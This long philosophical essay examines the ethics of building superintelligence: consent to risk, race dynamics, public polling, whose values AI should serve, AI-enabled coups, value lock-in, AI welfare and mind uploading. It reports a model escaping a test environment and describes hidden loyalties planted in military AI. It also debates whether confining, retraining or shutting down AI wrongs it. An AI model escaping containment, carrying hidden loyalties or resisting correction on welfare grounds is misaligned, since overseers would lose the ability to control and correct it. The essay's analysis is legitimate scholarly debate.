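Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery. A surgeon needs the patient's consent even for an operation that will probably succeed, but if a company built superintelligence, hardly any of the people it put at risk would have agreed. Even if the expected benefits outweighed the danger, that would not be enough to give the company the right to go ahead. Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?* objected in 2023 that a handful of chief executives had decided "on behalf of everyone else" that AGI should exist.

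Lack of consent alone cannot make it wrong to impose a risk. Drivers endanger pedestrians without asking their permission, and airlines do the same to people who live under flight paths. Anyone who thinks superintelligence is different has to explain why it requires consent when driving and flying do not.

### Driving, flying and extinction

Theories based on strict duties have trouble with risk. *Absolutist AI* (2023) explains that a duty that forbids killing only when death is certain would permit terrible gambles, while one that forbids any risk of killing would rule out small risks that seem obviously permissible. One compromise is to disregard risks below some threshold. The paper objects that a single threshold ignores severity, even though a small risk of killing a billion people is clearly worse than the same risk of killing one.

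The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposes a more useful test in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance*. Everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, but other considerations can override it if the exposure is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Driving meets this test fairly well. A driver endangers a cyclist, but the cyclist eats food that came by truck, may also drive, and is protected by traffic laws that bind everyone. Someone who lives under a flight path and never flies is a harder case, though she may benefit from medicines that arrive by air.

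Superintelligence currently fails this test. A farmer in Malawi poses no comparable danger to OpenAI's staff, and nobody has guaranteed him a share of what they might gain. This could change if companies accepted common rules and a binding duty to share the benefits.

Contractualists, who ask whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle, disagree about when to weigh people's complaints. Ex post contractualists consider the harm that people eventually suffer. Planes will sooner or later kill somebody on the ground, and her complaint is stronger than any passenger's complaint about slower travel, so this view seems to forbid aviation. Ex ante contractualists consider each person's prospects beforehand, so nobody can reasonably object to a tiny risk that comes with a larger benefit. Fried (2015) argues in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* that contractualists cannot handle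 risk without letting small benefits to many people justify a risk of serious harm to one, the kind of trade-off they set out to avoid.

The ex ante version may be too permissive about extinction. Road traffic kills about 1.2 million people a year, or roughly one person in 7,000. Suppose a superintelligence had a one-in-7,000 chance of killing everyone. Each person's risk of death and the expected number of deaths would be the same as from a year of traffic. If we look only at individual prospects, we cannot tell the two risks apart. On Bostrom's life-expectancy figures, even a far riskier launch could improve almost everyone's prospects, provided they all received the treatments.

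But traffic deaths leave survivors who can investigate the crash, lower the speed limit and compensate the victims' families. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* notes that people often treat compensation as a necessary part of justifying everyday risks. After extinction, nobody could pay or receive it. Traffic also consists of many separate accidents, so a society knows roughly how much harm driving does and can change its mind about accepting the risk. The first disaster caused by superintelligence might kill everyone before anyone could learn from it. An ex ante contractualist can account for some of this by comparing a launch with the alternatives, since people could reasonably reject a launch now if waiting would make it much safer.

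The one-in-7,000 figure is also generous, since the 5% that AI researchers gave in 2023 is 350 times higher. Even if a company claimed a risk of one in 7,000, the public would have to trust its calculation. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Hansson points out that, for non-experts, the possibility that the experts are wrong may be a dominant part of the risk. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the company's analysis is worthless and that the true risk is then 10%. This adds one in 1,000 to the risk, seven times what the company claimed.

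### Who could give consent

According to the encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics*, the most obvious approach for contract theories is to require the consent of everyone involved. Consent can justify the risk of a drug trial, including one for a medicine that AI designed, because patients who refuse can stay out of it. But a project that risks human extinction endangers everyone, so each person's refusal would have to count as a veto. No such project could ever meet this requirement, because even if 99.9999% of people agreed, about 8,000 would still refuse.

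A dying patient might also object that other people's vetoes of AGI deprive her of a possible cure. Most people think it is worse to kill someone than to fail to develop a treatment that might save them, so her claim does not simply cancel the claims of those who object to the risk. But her claim makes it seem unreasonable to give everyone a permanent veto.

Democracies let majorities decide which risks to impose on everyone. Citizens put up with risks they voted against partly because they had an equal say and can try to reverse the decision at the next election. They could not reverse it after extinction or a permanent loss of control. Still, an American law passed after open debate would have far more authority than a company board's decision. It could settle much of what American companies may do to Americans, but Americans are only about 4% of humanity.

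A national vote cannot settle what a country's citizens may do to everyone else. When France tested nuclear weapons in the Pacific, a vote in Paris could not have consented on New Zealand's behalf. The need for foreigners' consent favors restraint. A state can decide on its own not to build superintelligence, because refusing exposes foreigners to no new danger, though they may lose some benefits. Building it would require the consent of the foreigners put at risk, which the state cannot give for them.

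A treaty would come closer, since it could meet much of Hansson's test by setting a maximum risk, providing for inspections and guaranteeing poor countries a share of the benefits. But Tuvalu would count as much as India if each state had one vote, and many governments do not answer to their people. A world assembly of 1,000 citizens chosen by lot would avoid both problems. It would include about forty Americans and more than 170 Indians, who would all need to hear the best arguments on each side before voting. The University of Maryland (2025) used a similar format with 1,202 Americans, who read briefings on lethal autonomous weapons that experts from both sides had checked. Afterward, 74% favored working for a treaty to ban the weapons.

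Even a global majority could legitimately impose the risk only if it was low enough and fairly shared, because we do not normally think a majority may gamble with other people's lives whenever it likes. A majority decision would also leave out more than two billion children. Parents and governments decide for children, but they are supposed to do so in the children's interest, and on many assumptions children gain from a later launch.

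Future people cannot take part in the decision. Philosophers disagree about whether people who never exist lose anything, but anyone born under permanent AI rule would have to live with the result. A voting procedure could appoint trustees to speak for future people. Without trustees, it would probably favor benefits that arrive while the voters are alive.

### Public buy-in

The best-known demand for consent is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published in October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and under human control, and until the public strongly supports it. By July 2026 it had 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition. The signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Prince Harry, and Steve Bannon, a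 former adviser to Donald Trump.

In Hardin's (2026) launch announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, Stuart Russell describes the statement as "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures". This description omits the second condition, which would keep the prohibition in place as long as the public did not want superintelligence, even if every scientist considered it safe. The statement therefore requires public consent as well as safety, but it does not specify which public has to agree or how to measure its agreement.

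Most of the available evidence is American. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a poll that the Future of Life Institute released with the statement. For *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute made voters choose between pairs of policies. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* gives the results of a Data for Progress poll about a bill in Congress, and its *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* covers a Politico poll.

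| Date and sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sept.–Oct. 2025, 2,000 adults | How should "superhuman AI" be developed? | Never: 30%. Only after confirming it can be controlled and made safe: 34%. Through normal business or as quickly as possible: 16% |
| June 2026, 1,007 likely voters | Mandatory safety standards, or a ban on systems more powerful than today's? | Standards: 66%. Ban: 21% |
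| June 2026, same voters | A temporary ban, or no regulation? | Ban: 63%. No regulation: 17% |
| Sept. 2026, over 1,300 likely voters | Pause advanced AI until there are federal rules, and ban superintelligence permanently? | Support: 68%. Oppose: 25% |
| Sept. 2026, Politico's sample of Americans | Pause development of more advanced models, or continue? | Pause: 48%. Continue: 31% |

Support for a ban depends on the alternative. When the alternative was mandatory standards, 21% chose a ban, but 63% did when it was no rules. The best-supported finding is that people want someone to control the companies. In the June 2026 poll, 82% agreed that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can show that it can be controlled.

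The Future of Life Institute claimed more than its own poll supports. Its president, Max Tegmark, said that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. But the poll, published as *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), shows only that 5% want development "as quickly as possible". The other 95% include people who were unsure or would leave it to normal business. The institute's director, Anthony Aguirre, said that nobody building these systems had asked humanity whether this was acceptable, and that his institute had, but the poll surveyed only 2,000 Americans. The poll also suggests that public buy-in is possible, since at least half of respondents would accept superhuman AI on some terms.

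Respondents answered after reading a short description, which included the claim that many researchers think superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. Their answers fall far short of informed consent. Polls like this cannot authorize anyone to build superintelligence, but they are decent evidence that the companies lack the public's approval so far. They also offer some guidance on who should decide, since respondents preferred international scientific organizations and government regulators to AI companies. Gallup (2026) found that only 27% of Americans trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly.

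Americans also worry about falling behind. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a September YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, in which most wanted AI to slow down but also wanted the United States to develop it faster than China. Both can happen only if China slows down too. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll that made people choose between the two. Eight in ten preferred a careful approach, and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China.

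### "Someone worse will build it"

Many people who fear superintelligence help to build it anyway. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026, said researchers see the hazards clearly but continue because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop. AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* reports that President Trump similarly opposes a slowdown because he thinks China would gain an advantage.

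Stated in full, the argument needs four premises:

1. If we stop, someone else will build superintelligence anyway, and about as soon.
2. They will be less careful than we are.
3. If we build it too, our care will lower the total risk by more than our competition raises it.
4. We may help to impose a risk on people who have not agreed to it if this makes them safer than they would otherwise be.

Suppose a developer who believes all this estimates the risk of extinction as follows. The numbers are invented.

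| | Rival stops | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer stops** | 1% | 20% |
| **Developer builds** | 8% | 15% |

If the rival is certain to build, the developer should build too, because that lowers the risk from 20% to 15%. If the rival would stop, building raises the risk from 1% to 8%. If the developer is unsure what the rival will do, building reduces the risk only if the chance that the rival builds is above 7/12, or about 58%.

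The rival may also react to the developer's choice. Suppose it has a 60% chance of building if the developer stops, but a 90% chance if the developer builds, because it fears losing. The total risk is then 12.4% if the developer stops and 14.3% if it builds, so the argument fails even though the rival is more dangerous and will probably go ahead.

Suppose that both companies consider themselves the careful one, so each sees the same table. If each expects the other to build, both will build, and both will believe they are making the world safer, even though both would prefer the 1% risk they could have by stopping together. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Neither company wants to build if the other stops, so an agreement with reliable inspections might be enough to stop both. But if each company considers the profits and prestige worth an extra ten percentage points of risk, it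 will build whatever the other does. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, and an agreement will probably collapse unless there are penalties for breaking it.

Some people in the industry describe the problem similarly. Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI researcher, wrote that no one company or country can solve it "in isolation". Common Dreams reports that Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, called for the whole industry to take "meaningfully different actions" from its default path. The statistician Will Fithian replied that Wang had not said Meta would slow down, or that the government should force it to. Fithian wants companies to stop training new frontier models immediately and the United States to negotiate a deal with China.

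Such a deal would remove the first premise, that someone else will build superintelligence anyway. Critics of the race think people give up on a deal too early. Leo McKee-Reid, who runs an AI safety startup, points out that extinction would affect China too and that China is concerned about it. That is a good reason to negotiate, though it does not show that China would agree to a deal or keep it.

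The premise about being more careful is weaker than it looks. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said that his company is trying its best but does not yet have a plan to align superintelligence and is "not clearly on track to" have one. If nobody knows how to align it, a careful developer may be only slightly safer than a careless one. On Yudkowsky and Soares's view, both figures in the table's right-hand column would be close to 100%, so joining the race would achieve almost nothing.

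Competition can also make a careful company less careful. The Next Web reports that Anthropic dropped a unilateral commitment in its safety policy in February 2026, and that a version of its Mythos model escaped from a controlled test environment in April. A company that relaxes its precautions to keep up with competitors loses part of its reason for competing.

The moral premise, that we may impose a risk on people if this makes them safer, is plausible in emergencies. If a bus driver is drunk, a passenger may grab the wheel without asking the others, but she has to hand it over when a sober driver arrives. Similarly, the argument could at most justify building superintelligence while there was no safer option. A developer that sincerely accepts the argument should support laws that would stop every developer, including itself. AP reports that leaders of frontier AI companies have called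 for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up, which is at least consistent with the argument. Supporting specific limits that cost them money would be stronger evidence of sincerity.

### Those who left

Coxon decided that the argument did not justify continuing his work. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He wrote that the companies were "gambling with our lives" and left the industry. According to The Next Web, he thought their safety work was inadequate under so much competitive pressure, though he did not claim it was fake. He also thought that private companies should not make this decision alone.

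He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before his equity would have vested, so he no longer stood to gain from a higher Anthropic valuation. That counters the suspicion that his warnings about AI's power are advertising, but his prediction could be sincere and still be wrong.

Forlini (2026) complained in Fortune that Coxon failed to say what people should do. But NDTV quotes Coxon as saying that preventing a global race may require costly measures, such as a temporary ban on improving what models can do.

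Several researchers had resigned from AI companies with similar warnings before Coxon did, and most of the earlier public criticism was aimed at OpenAI (Fortune, 2026). Alex Turner, who helped prove the theorem about power-seeking described earlier, left Google DeepMind in June 2026. He agreed with Coxon that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone, and said his job had been to think about how to prevent that.

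Hubinger agreed with much of Coxon's warning but stayed at Anthropic. The two men did different work, which helps reconcile their choices. A pretraining researcher makes models more capable, so he speeds up the race even if he stays because someone worse might replace him. An alignment researcher may reduce the danger, and his replacement could well do less to reduce it. But his work may also help the company release more powerful models sooner, and his reputation may make the whole enterprise look more responsible than it is.

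## Ethical questions that remain if control succeeds

Suppose a company builds a superintelligence that always does what its owner wants. It never tries to escape, and its owner can correct it or switch it off at any time. Most of the arguments about extinction would no longer apply. But the owner would have to decide what the machine should do for everyone else, and would hold more power than any government has ever had. The machine might also have interests of its own. And people would have to find something to do in a world where machines did everything better.

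### Whose values it should serve

If the superintelligence discovered a treatment that stops aging, but factories could make enough for only 80 million people in the first year, someone would have to decide which one percent of humanity got it first.

If an AI simply obeys its owner, the owner decides what it does. A company might tell its AI to sell a treatment to the highest bidders, and an AI perfectly aligned with the company would do so. Obedience makes mistakes easier to fix, because the owner can give a new order, but it doesn't protect anyone from a greedy or badly informed owner. Gabriel (2020) points out in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that an AI could follow someone's intentions faithfully and still do harm, because those intentions can be irrational or unethical.

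The AI could instead serve everyone's preferences and infer them from what people do. But a poor farmer who doesn't bid for the treatment may not want it, may never have heard of it or may be unable to afford it, and the AI couldn't tell which from his behavior. Gabriel adds that people who have always had little often learn to want little, so this AI might give them the least. It might also count malicious preferences, such as a bigot's wish that a minority should go without.

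Asking what people would want if they were rational and well informed removes some mistakes, but such people could still be bigoted. The AI could also serve people's objective interests, such as health. It might then give medical treatment to people who refuse it on religious grounds, and it would still need a rule for choosing among billions of people who all have an interest in staying alive.

Chalmers describes two ways an AI meant to serve human values could go wrong. An AI whose goal is to fulfill people's values could do so by changing those values, for instance by persuading most of humanity not to want something. If it instead values the same things that people value, it could end up competing with them for those things.

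Even an AI that knew everyone's real preferences might be unable to combine them. Suppose humanity consists of three equal groups, which rank three policies as follows:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Youngest first | Lottery | Sickest first |
| Group B | Lottery | Sickest first | Youngest first |
| Group C | Sickest first | Youngest first | Lottery |

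Two-thirds of people prefer "youngest first" to a lottery, two-thirds prefer a lottery to "sickest first", and two-thirds prefer "sickest first" to "youngest first". Whichever policy the AI picks, two-thirds of people would prefer a specific alternative. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every method of turning individual rankings into a consistent collective one violates some condition that seems reasonable. People could still vote on the policy, but they would first have to agree on the voting rule.

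### What people would want on reflection

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposes that a superintelligence should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and "had grown up farther together". He starts with a simple case in which Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would not help him, because he would have chosen box B if he had known where the diamond was.

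For the aging treatment, the AI would predict what each person would think after learning the facts and arguing with others, and act where these predicted wishes agree. Strength and clarity count as well as numbers, so in Yudkowsky's example, a strong and clear wish of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused wish of 60%. He also wants the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring about a specific result. It might therefore block an auction that most people would come to regret, but leave open the choice between a lottery and "youngest first". Yudkowsky changed his mind about these weighting rules before he published the essay, and decided that the first version of the AI should mainly work out what procedure people would want for such decisions.

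The proposal gives the programmers no more say than anyone else, and it allows for the possibility that people's present values are wrong. But it is very hard to check, because anyone who disagrees with the result can be told that a wiser version of herself would have agreed. Yudkowsky recognizes this danger and puts less trust in predictions that people would not readily accept after an explanation. That safeguard is sensible between friends, but a superintelligence might be able to persuade people to accept almost anything. People's wishes might also stay in conflict however long they reflected. Yudkowsky wants the system to shut down safely if it cannot make sense of what humanity wants, but that would leave the original problem unsolved.

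Gabriel thinks the task is to find principles for AI that people with different moral beliefs can accept as fair. Even someone who had discovered the true morality probably could not convince everyone else of it, so building it into a powerful AI would mean imposing it on those who disagreed. He considers human rights as a starting point, because people support them for many different religious and philosophical reasons. But the most widely supported rights mostly forbid things. For example, they would forbid a company from testing a medical treatment on prisoners by force, but would not determine whom it should treat first.

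Gabriel also considers the "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment by the philosopher John Rawls in which people choose principles without knowing who they will be. People who did not know how rich they were would probably reject the auction. Gabriel suggests, more tentatively, that they might insist that AI benefit the worst off most. People could still disagree about the treatment, since the worst off could be those closest to death or young people in countries where few reach old age. The veil narrows the options, and people could then choose among the rest by vote or lottery.

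Real agreement is harder to find than hypothetical agreement. Gabriel cites an analysis of 84 sets of AI principles, which found that they converged on five values, including fairness and privacy, but differed deeply on what these words require. Companies had written the largest share of these sets, and Africa and South America were underrepresented. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) argues that a global consensus has real value only if it comes from a discussion that recognizes everyone's right to speak, partly because nobody has sole access to the truth.

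Gabriel doubts that engineers can fully separate the technical problem from the choice of values, though some hope to solve it first and add values later. Reinforcement learning trains a system to maximize reward, so it fits moral theories based on maximizing something, such as utilitarianism, better than theories based on rights. Companies now also train models on written principles, which can include rights. This makes rights easier to express but doesn't guarantee that the system will respect them.

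### Who would hold the power

The owner of an obedient superintelligence could ignore whatever principles other people prefer. Rulers have never had that freedom, because they depend on soldiers who obey, officials who collect taxes and workers who run essential services. When Communist hard-liners tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991, their coup collapsed within three days, partly because an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament. A ruler with obedient AI soldiers would not face such a refusal. If his income came from automated factories, he would also have less reason to keep his citizens healthy, educated or content.

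*AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes several ways a small group could exploit this. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that are loyal to him rather than to the law. An engineer or executive could build a hidden loyalty into systems that the army later adopts, and if those systems help build their successors, the loyalty could spread. The leaders of an AI project could also keep the most capable models to themselves and use them to plan a coup or hack into weapons.

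In a LessWrong comment on the report, a reader points out that if an AI seized a country and handed it to the person who gave the order, that would be evidence that alignment was working, because the AI had obeyed. The reader adds that such a coup would also make it much easier for a misaligned AI to take over, because the plotters would have to trust the AI to seize power and could not easily use other people to monitor it.

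No one has yet used AI to stage a coup, so the argument depends on how such a coup would work. A would-be dictator would still face foreign rivals with their own AI, and armies may be slow to give AI control of their weapons. These obstacles would matter less during an intelligence explosion, when a lead of a few months could mean an enormous difference in ability.

An obvious remedy is to build AI that refuses, as the KGB unit did. Anthropic took this approach in the constitution it published in 2026 for its Claude models. It observed that illegitimate seizures of power have needed many people's help, and instructed Claude to refuse such help even to Anthropic. This gives up some control, since an AI that can refuse a tyrant might also refuse a legitimate government by mistake. The loss is smaller if the AI only declines to take part and never resists correction. But then an owner who wants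 a coup can retrain it until it stops refusing, so the remedy depends on outsiders reliably checking what the owner does to the AI.

Sharing the most capable AI among several companies and branches of government would also make a coup harder, but it would give more people the chance to misuse the AI. People could also lose their influence slowly without anyone seizing power, a danger that the next section covers.

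### Making a mistake permanent

Even a well-meaning ruler could do harm by making a mistaken value permanent, which writers on the long-term future call value lock-in. Bad regimes have ended because rulers died, successors disagreed, citizens rebelled or rival countries did better. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI could remove these causes of change, because a digital system can keep many exact copies of a set of values, use them to repair errors, and enforce those values for as long as civilization lasts.

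If each generation has a 20% chance of recognizing and ending an injustice, the chance that the injustice lasts for twenty generations is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. A superintelligence that prevents any change to the founders' values would raise that chance to 100%.

Yudkowsky notes that segregated buses in the United States are still within living memory, and asks which of today's ordinary practices will horrify later generations, suggesting the caging of chimpanzees as one candidate. He therefore objects to giving an AI a short list of fixed principles, however good they seem, and thinks that extrapolating people's wishes would let their values keep improving. But he admits that different starting definitions might settle into different stable results. The programmers' choice of definition could then also lock in one set of values.

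Permanence can be good. Few people would object if slavery became impossible forever, and if nothing were locked in, a future tyrant could abolish every protection. Democratic constitutions suggest a compromise, which is to make the rules that let people notice and correct their mistakes, such as free speech and regular elections, the hardest to change. This would also lock in a political view, but one that people who disagree about almost everything else have reason to accept. The same reasoning favors a rule for the first year of the treatment against aging over a permanent one.

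### What people would owe the machine

If the docile machine Good hoped for has moral status, keeping it docile could be a serious wrong. Some philosophers think only conscious beings have moral status, while others think having desires is enough. No accepted theory identifies which physical systems are conscious. Some philosophers believe consciousness requires biology, but Chalmers thinks a system made of any material would be conscious if it were organized in the right way. He argues that nobody can explain how silicon could produce consciousness, but that the same is true of neurons.

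In *AI Welfare Risks*, the philosopher Adrià Moret argues that there is a realistic chance that near-future AI systems will be able to fare well or badly according to every major theory of well-being. If they can, two common safety measures might harm them. Restrictions on their behavior could stop them from getting what they want, and reinforcement learning could make them suffer if low rewards feel bad. The second possibility is very uncertain. Gabriel quotes a standard textbook that compares reward in animals to pleasure and pain, but the comparison doesn't show that low rewards feel bad to a computer.

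In *Is There a Tension Between AI Safety and AI Welfare?* (2025), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims consider a wider range of measures, including confining AI systems, monitoring them, deceiving them in tests, changing their goals and shutting them down. Doing the same to a person would mean imprisoning, spying on, lying to, brainwashing and killing them. Long, Sebo and Sims conclude that the tension between safety and welfare is moderately strong.

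Even doubtful moral status could be important if there are enough AI systems. If a company runs ten million copies of a model, and each copy has a 1% chance of mattering as much as a person, the copies have the same expected moral weight as 100,000 people. These figures are invented, and nobody knows whether ten million copies would be ten million subjects or one. But a 1% chance is far larger than the probabilities in Pascal's mugging.

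The simplest way to avoid these questions is not to create AI that could have moral status. But nobody knows at what point an AI could have it, and companies may reach that point while building more capable products. If they do, confinement is probably the easiest measure to defend. Governments may quarantine a traveler with a dangerous infection even if she has done nothing wrong, as long as the quarantine is short and bearable. An AI could be just as innocent and just as dangerous. The comparison justifies holding the AI while researchers study it, but not making it work indefinitely for someone else's profit.

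Whether shutting down a conscious AI amounts to killing it depends on what people preserve. Chalmers proposes that researchers study early AI systems inside a virtual world. If the systems turned out badly and were conscious, he writes, switching off the simulation would be "a form of genocide", but researchers could run it more slowly. The systems would notice nothing, because everything around them would slow down at the same rate. An AI that researchers save and stop completely could also resume later, which makes shutdown more like anesthesia than death, though a pause that nobody intends to end is hard to distinguish from death. In 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. Keeping the weights helps if the subject is the model, but it does not save a subject that is one running copy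 with its own memories.

Changing an AI's goals is harder to justify. The philosopher Steve Petersen argues that it can be permissible to design robots that sincerely want to serve people. Such a robot would not be serving against its will. It would also never have existed without its desire to serve, so like the child in Parfit's non-identity problem, it seems to have no complaint. Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza reply that a being with the moral status of a person should have enough self-respect to value its own interests, and that designing it to be servile is wrong even if it is happy. Their view is convincing if the AI is like a person, since few people would approve of breeding humans who loved servitude.

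Whether or not it is wrong to design willing servants, retraining an AI that already has other goals is worse, because it overrides the goals of someone who already exists. If those goals are dangerous, the alternative is to save the AI and stop running it until people know more. If a superintelligence would otherwise kill people, its overseers have no harmless choice. A threat to billions of lives could justify doing the AI great harm, but making a product slightly more profitable could not.

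Carl Shulman, in an interview quoted in a comment on *How do AI welfare and AI safety interact*, doubts that AI takeover and human disregard for AI's interests are as neatly opposed as people sometimes suggest. An AI that took over could create whatever other AI systems suited it, including ones that suffered, much as humans created factory farms. AI systems may therefore have their own reasons to want humans to prevent a takeover. This is a good argument for safety, but it doesn't excuse humans for treating AI badly once humans are safe.

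In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that letting AI systems own property and make contracts could make people safer by giving the systems something to gain from peace. This might work with AI of roughly human ability, but a superintelligence that could take everything would have less reason to bargain. Political rights would be riskier still, because an AI that could vote could copy itself nine billion times and outvote humanity.

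Some measures help both people and AI models. Better tools for understanding what happens inside a model could reveal whether it is deceiving people and perhaps whether it is suffering. Companies could also avoid training models to claim or deny having feelings, since such training makes the models' reports worthless as evidence.

### What people would live for

Chalmers sees four possible outcomes for humans in a world with superintelligence: they could die out, live apart from the machines, live among them as inferiors, or become superintelligent themselves. He fears that living as inferiors would make people's lives much less significant, even if the machines cared about nothing more than human happiness.

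Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) asks what would be left for people to do if technology had solved every practical problem. Most people could fill the time they now spend at work, but many leisure activities also serve a purpose that machines could serve better. Nobody would need to exercise if a pill kept them fit, and a robot might even be a better parent than a human. Bostrom still thinks life could be very good. People could enjoy pleasure and beauty, do things for their own sake, and set themselves goals that forbid help from machines, as players do in games. People would also still have to do some things themselves because it matters who does them, such as mourning a parent.

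Millions of people still play chess, although a computer beat the world champion in 1997. This supports Bostrom's optimism, but only for activities that, like chess, never had a practical purpose to lose. A doctor's satisfaction comes from helping patients who would be worse off without her, and she cannot replace it by setting herself a challenge. If she turned down a machine that cured them more reliably, she would keep her sense of purpose, but fewer of her patients would recover. People who live for work that strangers need would therefore lose the most, and those who live for their family and friends would lose less, unless those family and friends came to prefer the company of machines.

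### Whether an upload would survive

Chalmers prefers that people join the machines. He thinks people would eventually have to give up their biological brains and "upload" their minds to a computer to keep up with them. Scientists might freeze a brain, slice it into layers, record how its neurons connect and run a model of it on a computer. Or tiny devices might replace the neurons one at a time while the person stayed awake.

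An upload would matter little to the person if it had no experiences. Chalmers considers what would happen to consciousness if the brain were gradually replaced with parts that behave exactly like the old ones. If consciousness vanished suddenly, replacing a single neuron or something even smaller would have to end it, which is very hard to believe. If it faded slowly, the person would at some point have lost most of her experience, say all color or all sound, and would still sincerely insist that nothing had changed. Chalmers concludes that consciousness would most likely remain throughout. The argument is strong against the idea that neurons have a special power, but it assumes that a computer can imitate every relevant part of the brain perfectly. Someone who believes in a biological theory of consciousness could also accept that people might be badly wrong about their own fading experience.

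Even a conscious upload might not be the person who was scanned. In an example from Chalmers, a machine scans Dave's brain without harming it and creates a digital copy, so that there is now a BioDave and a DigiDave. BioDave seems to be the original, with a claim to Dave's house and friends, so DigiDave seems to be a new person. If DigiDave is not Dave while BioDave is alive, it is hard to see how destroying BioDave's brain could turn DigiDave into Dave.

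A different case suggests the opposite. Suppose surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain every month for 100 months. No single replacement seems to kill him, so he should survive the whole process. He should also survive if it takes hours or seconds instead of years, so it is unclear why replacing everything at once should be different.

The two arguments cannot both be right about instant uploading. An optimist can say that Dave splits into two people in the first case and that both are his survivors. A pessimist can say that the intermediate stages keep him alive in the second case, much as a ship can survive having its planks gradually replaced, while a replica built from scratch is a different ship. Chalmers leans towards optimism but would hesitate before letting anyone destroy his brain. He is fairly confident that people would survive a gradual upload. He also takes seriously the view that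 there is no deep fact about survival, in which case an upload may be almost as good as waking up tomorrow.

Philosophers disagree about whether a person would survive being uploaded. In a 2009 survey that Chalmers reports, 38% thought that a person would survive a teleporter that destroyed her body and rebuilt it from new matter, and 31% thought she would die. A 2020 survey asked directly about uploading, and about 27% answered that the person would survive and 54% that she would die. People deciding whether to upload will not have a settled answer to rely on, so nobody should pressure them into it, for instance by making it the only way to earn a living.

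People who merge with machines to protect what they value might also stop valuing it, because keeping up with a superintelligence would require much more than a faster copy of the same mind. Chalmers thinks a person could survive even a complete redesign of how she thinks, if it happened one part at a time and each stage was psychologically continuous with the last. But this continuity doesn't guarantee that she would keep her values. A woman of eighty is continuous in this way with the child she was at five, and may care about almost nothing the child cared about.

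## Present harms and extinction risk

AI software already sets the pace of work in some warehouses, and companies have trained image generators on artists' work without their consent. Several researchers who study such harms think warnings about extinction make those harms harder to fight, because politicians and journalists who worry about a future superintelligence pay less attention to them. If they are right, that is a reason to talk less about extinction even if the risk is real.

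### The critics in their own words

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Within days, DAIR (2023), a research institute founded by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, published a response by Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. They wrote that the letter addressed "none of the ongoing harms" from AI, which they identified as worker exploitation and data theft, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power. They also objected to describing AI systems as minds because this shifts blame away from companies, arguing that "accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders." They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and answer for what their products do. They also wanted the people AI already affects,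 such as gig workers and traumatized content moderators, to have a say.

Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reports Margaret Mitchell's objection that the letter's priorities benefit the institute's supporters. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she said. Melanie Mitchell, a different computer scientist, was milder in the 2024 interview that Swoboda and colleagues quote, saying that putting all the focus on existential threats "only takes the focus away from things that are really important right now".

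The journal *Nature* sided with the critics in a June 2023 editorial, which told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial's conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". The editorial argued that talk of all-powerful machines encourages countries to race to build them and lets a small group of technology executives dominate the debate about regulation.

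The philosopher Huw Price and the historian Matthew Connelly reply in *Nature and the machines* that the editors ignored the consequences of being wrong. If a leading journal persuades people to drop the subject and the danger turns out to be real, the mistake could be irreparable. This is a good objection to dropping the subject altogether, but a weaker objection to discussing it less, because neglecting present harms is also damaging, and that damage is certain.

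### Four alleged effects

Swoboda and colleagues turn the complaint into an argument with two premises:

1. Talk of existential risk has four effects. It increases hype and investment, it helps executives dominate policy debates while they call for self-regulation, it lets AI companies steer public discussion towards the future, and it leads politicians to aim their laws at future systems.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harm that AI does today.

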